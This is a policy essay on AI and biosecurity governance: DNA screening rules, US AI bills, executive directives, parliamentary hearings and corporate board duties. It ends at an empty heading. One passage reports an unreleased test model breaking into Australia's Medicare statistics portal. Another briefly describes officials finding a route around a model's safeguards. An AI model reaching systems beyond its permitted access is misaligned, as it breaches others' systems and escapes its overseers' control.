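American suppliers have screened voluntarily for years. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after 2002, when scientists first made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on common checks. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that policy replaced within 90 days.

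The White House published its DNA screening policy 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

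The arrangement resembles product regulation, with technical standards, certificates and inspections. But the inspectors check whether the supplier should have sold the DNA to a particular customer, rather than whether the DNA is well made.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. This is a far more serious threat to a university than most fines, but it does not deter a person with no federal grant.

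The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure understates the problem, because an attacker is less likely than a legitimate scientist to have a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but the policy does not require it. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen at all.

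Several scientists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified compliance real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and that a future president could revise the policy. CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, is also part of NIST, so a shortage of money at NIST could weaken control of both AI and the physical step.

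### A law for every supplier

Congress could close the gap with the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States, regardless of who pays for the research. The secretary of commerce would have a year to write binding rules on screening orders and customers, and would have to review those rules at least every two years. Auditors would check suppliers and test them at random intervals with simulated attacks. To limit the burden, the bill would let suppliers give universities with a good record a faster review and skip customer checks for clearly harmless sequences.

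A company that broke the rules could owe damages of up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. Suppose a supplier saves $200,000 a year by not screening and would owe the maximum once if caught. The damages alone would deter it only if the chance of being caught in a given year were above about 27%. Enough random tests could raise the chance that high. The supplier would also lose its certification. If it had federally funded customers, it would lose them too, which could cost it much more than the damages.

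The Senate bill calls screening a "stopgap" and would give the White House science office 90 days to assess the whole system of federal biosecurity rules and plan how to improve it. It has not become law. A similar House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced and sent to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The House passed a narrower bill on screening standards, H.R. 3029, in July, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. NTI wants the next Congress to merge the Senate bill and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in its term.

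The European Union may have a binding law first. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027, and report that member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. A supplier with revenue of $200 million could be fined up to $10 million, more than 13 times the maximum in the American bill. The United Kingdom has had detailed guidance since October 2024, covering orders, customers and benchtop machines, but suppliers can ignore it without penalty.

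Mehta and Hopkins argue that an American law would have effects far beyond the country. Buyers in the United States make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to them. The law might reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide if it covered the whole American market, which the November policy does not, and if foreign suppliers applied the same checks to their customers elsewhere. Neither condition has been met. NTI wants Congress to write the second into the law.

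### What screening cannot cover

Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because the largest companies screen and some others may do so without saying so. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of suppliers are in China, which has no national screening rules, although some big Chinese companies belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

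Suppliers that do screen also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped material that should have worried them, including 12 of the consortium's 13 members. This is a good reason for regular tests by an outside body, which both the November policy and the Senate bill provide for.

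Screening would have limits even if it were better enforced. Lists of known threats are less useful against something new, and AI design tools are making new sequences easier to produce. CSIS therefore wants screening software that uses AI to judge what a sequence might do, as well as whether it resembles one on a list. A dishonest employee of a respected institution may also pass every customer check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王方's report that dangerous biological work does not always require synthetic DNA. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals.

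### The case for overseeing the AI as well

These limits are the best argument for controls on AI models. According to Mehta and Hopkins, AI now affects nearly every stage of developing a biological weapon, and screening deals with only one. A model that refuses to help, or a developer that notices a worrying series of questions and alerts the police, might stop an attacker long before he orders DNA, or stop one who never needs to order it. AI developers are also few and easy to find, while there are hundreds of DNA suppliers in dozens of countries.

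However, an attacker can use a published model once one is good enough, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that restrictions can delay this by more than a few months. Refusals also hinder honest biologists every day, whereas most customers of a DNA supplier would hardly notice a well-run check.

Compulsory screening for all suppliers is the better first step, because it works against people who never used AI and does not require settling how much uplift AI provides. The government also needs to test models and design tools, even if it never blocks one, because the people who write screening software have to know what AI can now design. If tests showed large uplift at stages that screening does not reach, the case for restricting models would become much stronger. At present, the trial gives little support for severely restricting what novices may ask, but the companies' assessments give some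 support for carefully controlling what expert groups can do with the most capable models.

### How biosecurity differs from elections

People agree far more about what counts as harm in biosecurity than in elections. Both parties want to prevent epidemics, so a Republican and a Democrat could sponsor the same screening bill. In an election, the two sides often disagree about whether a claim is a distortion or a legitimate argument, and the officials who judge it may be candidates themselves. Even in biosecurity, though, scientists who all want to prevent epidemics, including Lipsitch, still disagree about which pathogen research is worth its risks.

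Biosecurity also has a physical checkpoint, because an attacker generally needs materials and equipment, and governments can regulate the companies that sell them. Elections have a similar physical check only on the vote count, which officials can verify against paper ballots. A false message needs no materials and reaches a voter in seconds, and a checkpoint should not stop a message that is true but one-sided.

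American courts have struck down several deepfake laws because they restricted political speech. A rule about whom a company may sell DNA to is much less open to a free-speech challenge because it restricts a sale. A law dictating which biology questions a chatbot may answer would be more vulnerable, since scientific information is also protected speech in the United States. Legislators worried about the courts therefore have another reason to start by regulating DNA sales.

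The need for secrecy makes biosecurity harder to oversee than elections. Openness usually helps protect elections, for example when campaigns disclose who paid for an ad or citizens watch the count. But publishing the full results of a biological test could show an attacker which model to use or which supplier to try. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by staff of Sentinel Bio, lists four goals for 2030. One is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that public information should not reveal which suppliers might let a bad order through. Another is that 90% of suppliers should recognise worrying sequences in realistic tests.

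The two goals conflict slightly, because the public cannot tell whether suppliers have reached 90% unless somebody publishes a result. Secrecy that hinders attackers can also protect a careless supplier or a developer whose safeguards failed. The Senate bill would have the secretary of commerce tell Congress every year how many suppliers have passed, but that number would not show how badly the others did. Overall pass rates could be published without naming anyone, while a few cleared inspectors and legislators saw the details. Voters would then have to trust those people to act on what they read.

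## What accountability through elected bodies can and cannot provide

Elected bodies can decide which risks people must bear without individual consent, make binding law, compel testimony and spend public money. No company, auditor or panel of scientists has any of these powers on its own. Voters can also remove the members of elected bodies.

The first power matters most for societal-scale risk. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can ask everyone who might catch an engineered disease whether they accept that risk. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model imposes the risk on the whole population, and one that blocks the model denies the same people its benefits. Elections give each adult citizen a say in who decides and a chance to replace them, but not the individual consent that a patient gives. That authority also ends at the border. Australians have no vote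 for Congress, even though an epidemic that began with an American model could reach them.

### Democracy or rule by experts

Most legislators know little about how AI models work, which is a reason to consider leaving the decisions to people who do. The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) examined this idea for nuclear weapons, the field that seemed to suit it best, in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He called it guardianship, meaning rule by a specially qualified elite, and traced it back to Plato. Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and what Dahl called virtue, the will to put the public good above their own.

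Dahl saw no reason to think that weapons experts were better qualified than anyone else to make moral judgments. They had to decide whether a country may threaten a nuclear war in order to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Training in physics or strategy does not equip a person to answer these questions, and Dahl suspected that it might even dull their moral sense.

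Their technical record was also mixed. American planners decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. Critics relying on common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of the lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads.

Dahl's most useful argument for AI policy is that technical expertise does not qualify people to decide which risks are worth taking. Suppose a flu is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so calculating the average is not enough to choose between them. Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people switch from the first programme to the second when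 the same options are worded differently, and that sophisticated people do so as often as others. Similarly, biologists can help estimate the chance that a model will contribute to an epidemic, but they are not trained to judge how large a chance is worth accepting for faster drug research.

Dahl did not object to governments using experts, but he distinguished delegating authority, which the people can take back, from surrendering it, which they could undo only by revolution. An AI agency run by scientists is therefore compatible with democracy as long as legislators can change its instructions or abolish it.

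This argument works better against permanent rule by experts than as a defence of how democracies actually make such decisions. Dahl himself wrote in a 1953 essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes did not "operate effectively" in atomic energy policy. In her *Review of Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1986), Schaefer reads the book as claiming that guardianship had already replaced democracy in practice, and that the remedy was better-informed citizens. Secrecy and concentrated executive power are still central to the scholarly debate on nuclear weapons, for example in van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*. AI policy is easier in one respect. A president may have only minutes to respond to a missile attack, but a government deciding whether a developer may release a model usually has weeks, which leaves time for written reasons and a court hearing.

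### Disaster relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Even well-informed politicians may neglect a danger if preventing it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

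Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

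Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra $6.7 million spent on preparedness over two election cycles prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or roughly $7 for each dollar. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out. Counting later years at a discount, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average over past projects, and they warn that the next project might save less.

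Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not relief money for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, which suggests that people respond partly to what they personally receive. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) summarises later research that attributes opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters. If this is right, better information could change the incentive, much as Dahl hoped.

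Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA is a form of preparedness that gives voters no direct payment. If it works, an attacker gives up and the public never hears about the attempt. The study covers presidents and natural disasters, not the regulation of companies, so it can't show how voters will respond to AI laws. But it gives good reason to expect that legislators will do too little before a disaster and spend freely after one.

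### Eleven bills and a divided Congress

In the United States, the main attempt at a federal AI law began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena reports that a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan divided most of the draft into 11 bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July.

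By mid-September none of these bills had reached the House floor. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan, his partner on the bill, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without him, since he had not agreed to the changes. On 4 December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on the core of a law or on whether it should override state rules.

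The technology moves faster than this. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, companies would have released about a dozen between the June draft and early December.

Congress can act quickly after a shock. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, then spent years arguing over what it had approved. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect something similar with AI and see the choice as between careful regulation now and panicked, indiscriminate regulation later.

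Part of the delay comes from how Congress divides its work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. But Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' authority. A single panel could build knowledge and consider a bill as a whole, but the existing committees would lose control of a subject that now attracts much attention.

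Congress has also cut its own expertise. In 1995, to save about $20 million a year, it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff had explained technical subjects to members of both parties since the 1970s. Members can still get advice from other congressional staff and from witnesses, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies Congress wants to regulate.

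Those companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Such spending can influence other legislators even when the target wins, because they can see that sponsoring a similar bill could lead a group to spend against them.

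### The executive acts without a statute

While Congress worked on its bills, the Trump administration responded on its own to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April 2026. The president planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

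Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some people involved had wanted the reviews to be mandatory, but Sacks secured the voluntary system and the shorter period.

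CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that the order might make little practical difference, because most leading developers already let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models. It also criticised the order for putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearing house for software flaws, while departments with more technical knowledge of cybersecurity would only advise.

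A week later, the public reportedly lost one of its few independent sources of information on these models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was expected to keep testing in private. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

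The same week, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

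The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and because CAISI's reports were suspended, outsiders had no government findings to compare with its claim.

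The White House defended the directive as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly and quietly, because publicly explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the government could have published its legal basis and the kind of harm it feared without describing the method. Dean Ball told Axios the sudden cut-off showed that the administration's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its own programme to sell American AI abroad. An unnamed tech industry source told Axios that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to buying American AI.

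Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. In early July the administration approved a wider launch. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and several senators had to write asking for basic information about it. Without that information, even members of Congress could not judge what the executive was doing.

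These events led the Center for American Progress to argue, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The centre is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects to his doing so in secret and without clear authority from Congress. In its hypothetical example, officials could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, and nobody outside would know.

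The charge is partly right. A licensing system makes it unlawful to release a product without permission, and no published rule made it unlawful. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's model offline with no public explanation, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. CSIS had expected practice to hardly change, but that view was out of date within a month.

### What a statute with court review would change

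The directive's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security calls the directive's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

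The 2018 act also exempts the department's decisions from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still raise constitutional claims, but a judge would not ordinarily ask whether the department had good evidence or had considered the costs.

If the FRONTIER Act's emergency power had governed the same dispute, the secretary of commerce would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard if the only evidence was a handful of minor software flaws. Anthropic could have gone to court. A provisional order issued on 12 June would have lapsed on 27 July unless the government took further steps. If officials had stronger evidence that they could not publish, they could have shown it to a judge in private.

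Court review has limits, though, because judges usually defer to the government on national security, and even a week's delay can be expensive for a company or dangerous for the public. A new statute would also achieve little if officials could still use the export law whenever they found the new procedure inconvenient. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses. Congress would have to write this into the act explicitly.

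The companies would also gain some certainty. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and complained that this directive did not meet that standard. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that only Congress can provide stability, while a few phone calls can change the president's policy.

### Delegating decisions to an agency

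Congress cannot rewrite a law whenever someone invents a new way around a model's safeguards. It normally sets a goal, authorizes an agency to write the detailed rules, and keeps control through the agency's budget, public hearings and the power to amend the law. Dahl would have called this delegation, since Congress can take that authority back.

Recent Supreme Court rulings have made delegation harder to design. For 40 years, when a statute was ambiguous, judges generally accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court had already required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political significance.

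Suppose a law told an agency to prevent "catastrophic risk" from AI but did not define the term, and the agency decided that it included the manipulation of elections. Before 2024, a court would have asked whether that reading was reasonable. Now it would ask whether it was the best one, and a developer would have a good chance of persuading the judge that Congress had meant only deaths and physical damage. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by defining important terms or by expressly giving the agency authority to define them. But they would have to agree on more of the hard questions first, which would slow the bill's passage.

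Agencies keep more freedom on technical facts. In *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental review of a railway, the Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's factual judgements. An agency's finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore probably be safer in court than a bold interpretation of the statute.

Other rulings concern the president's power to dismiss regulators. Congress used to protect some regulators by allowing the president to remove them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down this protection for an agency with a single director. In September 2025, it let Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission take effect while it considered the 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

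The president's power to dismiss officials makes an agency more accountable to voters, who can blame the president they elected for what it does. But it also weakens protection against favouritism, because a regulator could lose her job for blocking a model made by the president's friends or approving one made by his critics. The under secretary who would run the FRONTIER Act's system would be part of the Commerce Department in any case. Written reasons, published findings and access to the courts are therefore safer protections for an AI law than a promise that its regulator will be independent.

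### An Australian committee questions OpenAI

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing got into a private statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address. The company says the model reached no personal health records.

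A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The 12-member committee, which included government, opposition and independent politicians, then asked why nobody had called a minister. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which he admitted was "not good enough".

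Kwon also made commitments that the committee can check later. He said OpenAI would notify victims at once, even before it understood what had happened, and would review its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said that it now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet, and that it would support a law requiring it to disclose incidents. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

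In Bovens's terms, the committee obtained an explanation and could pass judgement on it, but it could not fine OpenAI. The explanation was the company's own account of what its model had done. Testimony under questioning is valuable, but checking it requires people who can read the technical logs. The government has set up a task force to investigate. A hearing of this kind examines more than the company's failings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported that emails and texts showed delays and worries in Canberra.

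OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the committee. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses, but they have no practical way to enforce a summons against someone who stays in the United States. The power to compel testimony is therefore weaker in a country that hosts none of the leading developers. The Australian government can still apply pressure in other ways, such as through public contracts and market access.

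It is hard to say how much the hearing itself changed. Kwon said that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, but the alert came the week before he testified. The company may have been responding to the prime minister's public criticism or preparing for the questions it knew were coming. Either would be an effect of political accountability, but that effect depends on the public already knowing about the first breach.

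The US Congress can do more, because the companies are under its jurisdiction. In October 2015, a Senate subcommittee ordered the chief executive of Backpage, a classified ads website, to hand over documents about how it dealt with sex trafficking. He refused. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and in August 2016 a judge ordered him to comply. The resulting report, published in January 2017, showed that the company had edited ads to hide signs of crime. Congress got the information it needed, but the process took 15 months, which is longer than many AI models remain among the most capable.

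### What the 2026 midterms decided

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that they took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll that put the share at 56%, and reports that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

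These figures show that AI mattered to voters, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Healy and Malhotra, but they do not show what voters wanted Congress to do. A voter angry that a data centre would raise her electricity bill and one afraid of an engineered epidemic could have given the same answer. Both also had to choose between candidates with positions on taxes, immigration and much else. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but those people may still disagree about bans, audits and lawsuits.

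The proposals before the new Congress differ at least as much, and a legislator could claim the election result as support for any of them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead model testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

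Passing these bills will be difficult. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, that would mean 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Some Republicans support stricter rules. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has members from both parties, who plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

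Investigations need only a majority, so they will probably come first. Lau and colleagues list chip exports, the government's use of AI surveillance and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate. Committees could demand the unpublished August framework and the evidence behind the Fable 5 directive. If the administration refused, the dispute might last for much of the two-year Congress.

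The officials who issued that directive are appointed, so voters did not get to judge them, and the next presidential election is in November 2028. State governments may act sooner. The Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states, and the only American laws so far that specifically bind frontier developers are state laws. Whether those laws survive depends partly on the same Congress, which has yet to decide whether to replace them with a federal law.

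## What accountability through corporate boards can and cannot provide

An AI developer's directors have much more direct control over it than legislators do. They can request the company's documents immediately, whereas a congressional committee may wait more than a year for them. If the directors object to what they read, they can stop the project or dismiss the chief executive. However, they answer mainly to the company's shareholders.

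### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI's main business, Anthropic and Nvidia are Delaware companies, like most large American corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in the interests of the company and its shareholders, not their own.

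In Bovens's terms, directors answer to two forums. Shareholders elect the board and can vote it out. The Delaware Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, hears claims that directors have breached their duties. A shareholder usually brings such a claim on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

The court starts from the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision was good for the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts this presumption, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise. The rule exists because shareholders want companies to take risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out can easily mistake bad luck for carelessness.

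Directors who don't inform themselves lose this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without studying what it was worth. The state legislature responded by allowing companies to exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders seeking damages therefore generally have to prove disloyalty or bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

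### The duty to monitor

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but sometimes a board makes no decision because it never hears about the problem. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments.

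The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and he thought such a claim might be the hardest to win in corporate law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach and held that directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Either breach counts as disloyalty, so a company cannot waive the damages.

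Judges dismissed almost all such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it made, laid off more than a third of its workers and needed an emergency investor. Its managers had received several warnings about listeria in the factories, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

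Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court let the case go ahead, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

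The Boeing case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery found, on the facts the shareholders alleged, that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. It let the claim proceed on both grounds from *Stone*. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families got none of that money and had to sue the company separately.

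A frontier developer's control over its own models is probably mission critical in the same sense, especially since the Hugging Face breach. A board with no committee for it and no minutes showing that directors discussed it would be taking a legal risk. But the directors' duty is to have a reporting system and respond honestly to its reports. If they receive a monthly report on weapons risks, debate it for an hour and release the model anyway, they have probably done what Delaware law requires.

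### Great risk without a breach

Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which is worth $50 billion and whose AI has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, would gain $300 million in value by releasing the model. The shareholders' expected loss is only about $50 million, so the release makes them about $250 million richer on average, while the expected harm to everyone else is almost $1 billion. Directors who think only of the shareholders have a good reason to approve the release, and the business judgment rule would protect them.

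The duty to monitor would do little to change this. After the 2008 financial crisis, shareholders of Citigroup sued its directors for ignoring signs that the mortgage market was about to collapse. The Court of Chancery dismissed most of the case in 2009 because the duty mainly concerns illegal conduct, and a bank may lawfully take big business risks. Releasing a dangerous AI model is also a business risk unless a law forbids it.

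AI safety statutes can affect boards beyond the fines they impose. Delaware does not allow directors to knowingly break the law, even if doing so is profitable. If directors knew that their company was ignoring a safety plan required by a law like Illinois's, shareholders could accuse them of bad faith. Clear statutory safety duties also give boards something definite to monitor.

The people at risk cannot enforce directors' duties, because directors owe those duties to the company. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic can try to sue the developer for her injury, but she can't sue its directors for breach of duty. Even a shareholder usually has to show first that most of the board could not judge the claim fairly, and he must also point to some harm to the company. If a release hurt the public but made the company richer, the company would have no loss for him to recover.

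### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Directors of such a company can reject a profitable release because it would endanger the public, without having to claim that caution will increase profits in the long run.

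Public benefit corporation status gives directors more freedom to weigh the public interest against profit, but it does little to make them use it. Under Delaware's statute, they owe no duty to a person simply because she has an interest in the company's public purpose or is affected by its conduct. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a private company worth $500 billion, that stake would cost $10 billion, and investors with that much at stake usually want a return. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%, so far more shareholders could sue if the company went public.

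A lawsuit against the directors would still be difficult to win, because they have met their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose every two years, but the statute does not require it to publish the report. Shareholders can also vote to give up the company's status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began with that status in Nevada and had dropped it by May 2024.

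### What insiders can see and stop

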